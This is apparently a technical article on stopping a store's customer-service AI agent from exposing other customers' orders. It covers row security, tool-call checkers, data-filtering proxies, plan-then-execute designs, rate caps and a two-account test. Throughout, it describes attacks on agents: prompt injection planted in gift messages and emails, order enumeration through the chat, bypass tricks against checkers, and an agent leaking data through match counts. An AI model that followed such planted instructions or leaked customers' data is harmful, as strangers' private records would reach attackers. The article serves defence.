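PgBouncer, a connection pooler for PostgreSQL, has a mode that assigns each connection to a client for one transaction at a time. PgBouncer's *Features* lists `SET` as never compatible with that mode. Citus Data's *PgBouncer Connection Pooler for Postgres Now Supports More Session Vars* (2024) gives a harmless example in which one client changes a display format and another client's format changes too. PgBouncer keeps a few standard settings, such as the time zone, consistent for each client, but not `app.customer_id`.

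The remedy is `SET LOCAL`. django-rls-tenants' *Connection Pooling* warns that the library, which adds row rules to Django web applications, uses a longer-lasting setting by default, so anyone running it behind a pooler has to switch on the option to use `SET LOCAL`.

Kostya found that a setting made with `SET LOCAL` reads as an empty string after the transaction. If the shop records guest orders with an empty customer number, a request that doesn't name the customer will match all of them. The policy should therefore reject an empty value.

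Pooling can also become less efficient. AWS's *Avoiding pinning an RDS Proxy* explains that Amazon's pooler reserves a connection for one client once that client sets a PostgreSQL variable. This avoids the mix-up but loses much of the benefit of sharing connections.

Row security based on a setting also works only if the model can't run arbitrary SQL. An ordinary account can change a custom setting like `app.customer_id`, so a model that writes whole queries could set it to a different customer. In a related design, the shared login switches to the customer's own database role for each request. *Proposal*, a suggested change to PostgreSQL, points out that SQL run during the request can switch the role back. The shop should let the model supply only the values for prepared queries.

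### ScopeGate's checks on each call

Row rules are no help when the records are in a courier's system or a payment service. The shop can instead run a check between the model and the tools, which reads each proposed call and decides whether to execute it. Mellafe Zuvic, whose audit found no such check by default in three agent toolkits, built ScopeGate to supply one. It applies five rules, and no model takes part in the decision:

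| Rule | When ScopeGate refuses a call |
|---|---|
| Scope | The policy doesn't list the tool |
| Authorization | A restricted argument has a value outside the tool's allowed list |
| Money ceiling | The amount isn't a finite number between zero and the tool's limit |
| Idempotency | An action that needs a one-time key, which prevents accidental repeats, doesn't have one |
| Default deny | The call fails any other rule, or the check itself hits an error |

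The operator writes the policy, and nothing the model produces may change it. If the model could add to the allowed list, an attacker who used an injection to change a payout account could also get the new account approved.

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 prepared bypasses, such as lookalike characters, misspelled tool names and unusual number formats, and ScopeGate blocked them all. He then gave an attacking model, GLM-5.2, 40 rounds and told it why each refused call had failed. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. The other 11 rounds produced nine malformed calls and two legitimate ones, and ScopeGate allowed the legitimate ones. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

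ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call, so these tests mainly catch coding mistakes. They caught one in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number" as a payment amount because a simple comparison with the limit didn't reject it. A longer test might find others.

Even a perfect ScopeGate wouldn't protect Ana with the policy Mellafe Zuvic tested. His main example is a merchant with one approved payout account, which a fixed list describes well. Orders are different:

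Fixed list: allow if `order_id` is in A

Ownership: allow if the owner of `order_id` is the current customer

The list A belongs to the tool and is the same for every caller. Ben can read Ana's order if the list contains all 200,000 order numbers, but the agent can't help Ana if it contains only Ben's. The shop could build a new list from the order database at the start of each chat, but that list would miss an order the customer placed a minute later. The shop can avoid this by looking up the order's owner at each call and comparing it with the customer in the session. The check in the Verdict mock shop worked that way.

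### Filtering what comes back

A check on the request can't remove a sensitive field from a record that the customer may read. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, put a proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy can refuse a call, add a condition to a query, or remove rows and fields from the result before the model sees them. The data owner sets the maximum access, and the policy for a particular agent can only narrow it.

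The researchers work at Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the system. They tested a simplified version with four models on 71 tasks, using mock copies of two business systems. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden action went through:

| Outcome | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|
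| Any failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact value appeared in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Agent did what the user asked | 79.1% | 60.9% |

Without either protection, the exact value appeared in 27.5 per cent of answers, and protected data reached the model in 55.1 per cent of trials. The prompt rules therefore reduced what the models disclosed but barely changed what they read. A reply to Ben that contains none of Ana's data doesn't show that the agent never read her order.

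Completed requests fell partly because the test included ten tasks the policy was supposed to refuse and two it was supposed to put on hold. The drop is therefore not an estimate of how often the proxy would obstruct honest customers.

Row limits alone were much less effective. In a separate comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6, controls on calls and rows prevented failure in only 46.7 per cent of trials, because permitted records still contained protected fields. Adding field removal raised this to 69.4 per cent. The shop could likewise leave the street address out of `get_order`, since Ana already knows her address and a courier status is less useful to a thief without it.

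One leak got past the proxy, which hid an email field from the results but still let the agent filter by that field. The agent tried different fragments of text and reported how many rows matched. If the shop's search tool counted matches across everyone's orders, Ben could learn about Ana's orders without opening any of them. The tool has to apply the ownership condition before it counts matches.

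The proxy selects its policy based on the agent's identity. Ben and Ana use the same agent, so the shop's platform would also have to send the proxy the current customer's identity.

### Working out ownership from the database

A company can't always change the faulty application. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a proxy that sits in front of an unmodified web application and adds the missing ownership check. BACGuard reads the caller's identity from the login token or session. It finds the record's owner through foreign keys, the columns that link one table to another, such as the customer number on an order. If the caller is neither the owner nor an administrator, it blocks the request.

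Ndebugre compared BACGuard with a web application firewall, which looks for known attack patterns, on VAmPI, a deliberately vulnerable application. The firewall blocked 40 per cent of the attacks and 25 per cent of the legitimate requests. An ownership attack contains no suspicious pattern. BACGuard's main version blocked all 150 attacks and none of the 810 legitimate requests.

Those 150 attacks were five scenarios repeated 30 times, so they provide little evidence of how BACGuard would handle new kinds of attack. BACGuard also blocked every attack on five more applications, three of them real products with known flaws. On a further application that Ndebugre hadn't used during development, it blocked five unauthorised requests and allowed the one legitimate request. An early round of 22 evasion attempts revealed two ways to bypass it, using doubled slashes and duplicate parameters. After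 Ndebugre fixed both, 180 further attempts failed.

Most decisions needed no language model. A standard policy engine reached the same verdicts on requests as BACGuard when Ndebugre gave it the same facts, so BACGuard's contribution is finding out who owns what. The exception was a VAmPI page that returned other people's data in reply to a permitted request. A language model caught the leak by inspecting the response.

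BACGuard needs ownership data that it can read and interpret correctly. In invented database designs with shared records, a rule that admitted only owners blocked three of five legitimate requests. A version that also read the sharing tables and left unclear cases to the application blocked none. If the shop let gift recipients track their parcels, an owner-only rule would block them too. Without access to the database, BACGuard can't check ownership unless the application offers another way to look it up.

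It also needs the identity of the person asking. If it sat in front of the shop's order service, it would receive only the support application's key, whether the request came from Ben or Ana. The shop would have to place it where the customer's login is still available, or have the agent's software pass that login along. The version without a language model also allows requests it can't interpret by default, which a company protecting private records should change.

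### Fixing the plan first

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a plan-then-execute pattern that protects against instructions hidden in a gift message or an email. The model makes a fixed list of tool calls from the user's request before it sees any outside content. When Ana asks about her parcel, the plan is to call `get_order` with 10482 and write a reply. A gift message in the result can't add 500 more lookups, because the software runs only what is in the plan.

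*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) suggests limiting tools in a similar way, so that each step of a plan gets only the tools it needs from among those the agent's role allows.

The plan has to fix the arguments in advance as well as the tools. Suppose the clerk asks her agent to read a customer's email and look up the order it mentions. The order number comes from the email, so whoever wrote the email can choose which order the agent opens. But the plan contains only one lookup, so the writer gets one order instead of the 5,000 that the clerk can read. A plan that includes a search tool or free-form SQL gives much weaker protection, since one call can return thousands of rows.

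Fixed plans also make an agent less flexible. If Ana's order turns out to be in two parcels, the agent can't decide to check the second one unless the plan allowed for it.

Ben can ask for 500 orders, and the model will put 500 lookups in the plan. The model makes the plan from his message, which is treated as trusted input, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the pattern doesn't stop injections in the user's own prompt. Other designs that separate trusted from untrusted text share this limit. In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) divide the agent into a trusted part and a restricted part that handles outside data. They report no successful attacks on two benchmarks, but they assume throughout that the user is the victim.

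### Caps and alerts

If the shop can't check ownership yet, it can at least slow enumeration. Long random order numbers do this well when the tool accepts only those numbers, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but they don't help once an attacker has a valid one.

A cap limits how many orders the agent will look up. The software that runs the tools has to enforce it, because a model can lose count or accept an excuse. What the cap counts also matters. Suppose the shop numbers its 200,000 orders consecutively, and Ben can make 20 lookups in a ten-second turn. With a limit of five different orders, he would need:

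| Limit | Orders per day | Time to read all 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 172,800 | 28 hours |
| Five per chat, with a new chat every ten seconds | 43,200 | under 5 days |
| Five per customer per day | 5 | 110 years |
| Five per customer per day, with 1,000 accounts | 5,000 | 40 days |

The limit per chat achieves little because Ben can keep starting new chats. The limit per customer is effective unless he can create accounts in bulk, so the shop would also want to make that difficult. The customer limit will annoy the occasional customer with six parcels on the way, who should be able to reach a person. A limit of five lookups also doesn't stop Ben from finding Ana's address, which takes only one.

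Each lookup also needs a limit on the records it returns, or one call to `list_orders` could return 100 orders while using only one unit of the allowance. The proxy Millstone and colleagues built counts the records after the backend replies, so the limit holds even if the backend doesn't enforce it.

An alert can use the same count. The shop should count distinct order numbers per customer and per session, because Ana may ask about order 10482 ten times in an afternoon, while Ben asks about a new order each time. To do this, it must record the customer with every tool call. If the alert goes off at ten orders a day, a patient attacker can still read nine a day, or about 3,300 in a year.

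Semgrep's *The OWASP API Security Top Ten* recommends an alert whenever someone sends an identifier that the system never issued. The alert works best when order numbers are random. If one six-digit number in five is in use, Ben has about one chance in 3,000 of making five guesses without triggering it. If the numbers are consecutive, nearly all his guesses match real orders, so the alert rarely fires. When it does fire, the shop should suspend Ben's session, but only after several misses, since honest customers mistype numbers too. Semgrep also advises blocking the sender's network address at once, but here the requests come from the shop's own agent, so a block would cut off every customer.

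### A test with two accounts

The shop can find out whether it is exposed by using two test customers. OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)* recommends at least two users who own different records, so that the tester doesn't have to guess what belongs to someone else. For an agent, the test has four steps:

1. Place an order from each account, with invented details and a different made-up phrase in each gift message.
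2. Sign in as the first customer and ask the agent for that customer's own order.
3. In a new chat, ask in ordinary words for the second customer's order by its number. Repeat this several times, and search the tool results as well as the replies for the second phrase.
4. Leave out the model. Run the tool's code with the first customer's session and the second customer's order number.

| Own order | Other order, through the chat | Other order, without the model | Result |
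|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | Returned | Returned | Exposed |
| Returned | Model refuses | Returned | Exposed, with only the model in the way |
| Returned | Not found | Not found | This tool checks ownership |
| Not found | Not found | Not found | The tool is broken, so the test shows nothing |

A test through the chat alone would miss the case in the second row. A tester might see twenty refusals and conclude that the shop is safe, even though the tool would return the order to anyone who found the right wording.

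The tester should repeat the last two steps for every tool that reads or changes a customer's records, and then swap the accounts. The test has to use the same kind of database account and connection pool as the live system. Semgrep advises teams to block a release if its authorization tests fail, which would keep a new tool that lacks the ownership condition from reaching customers.
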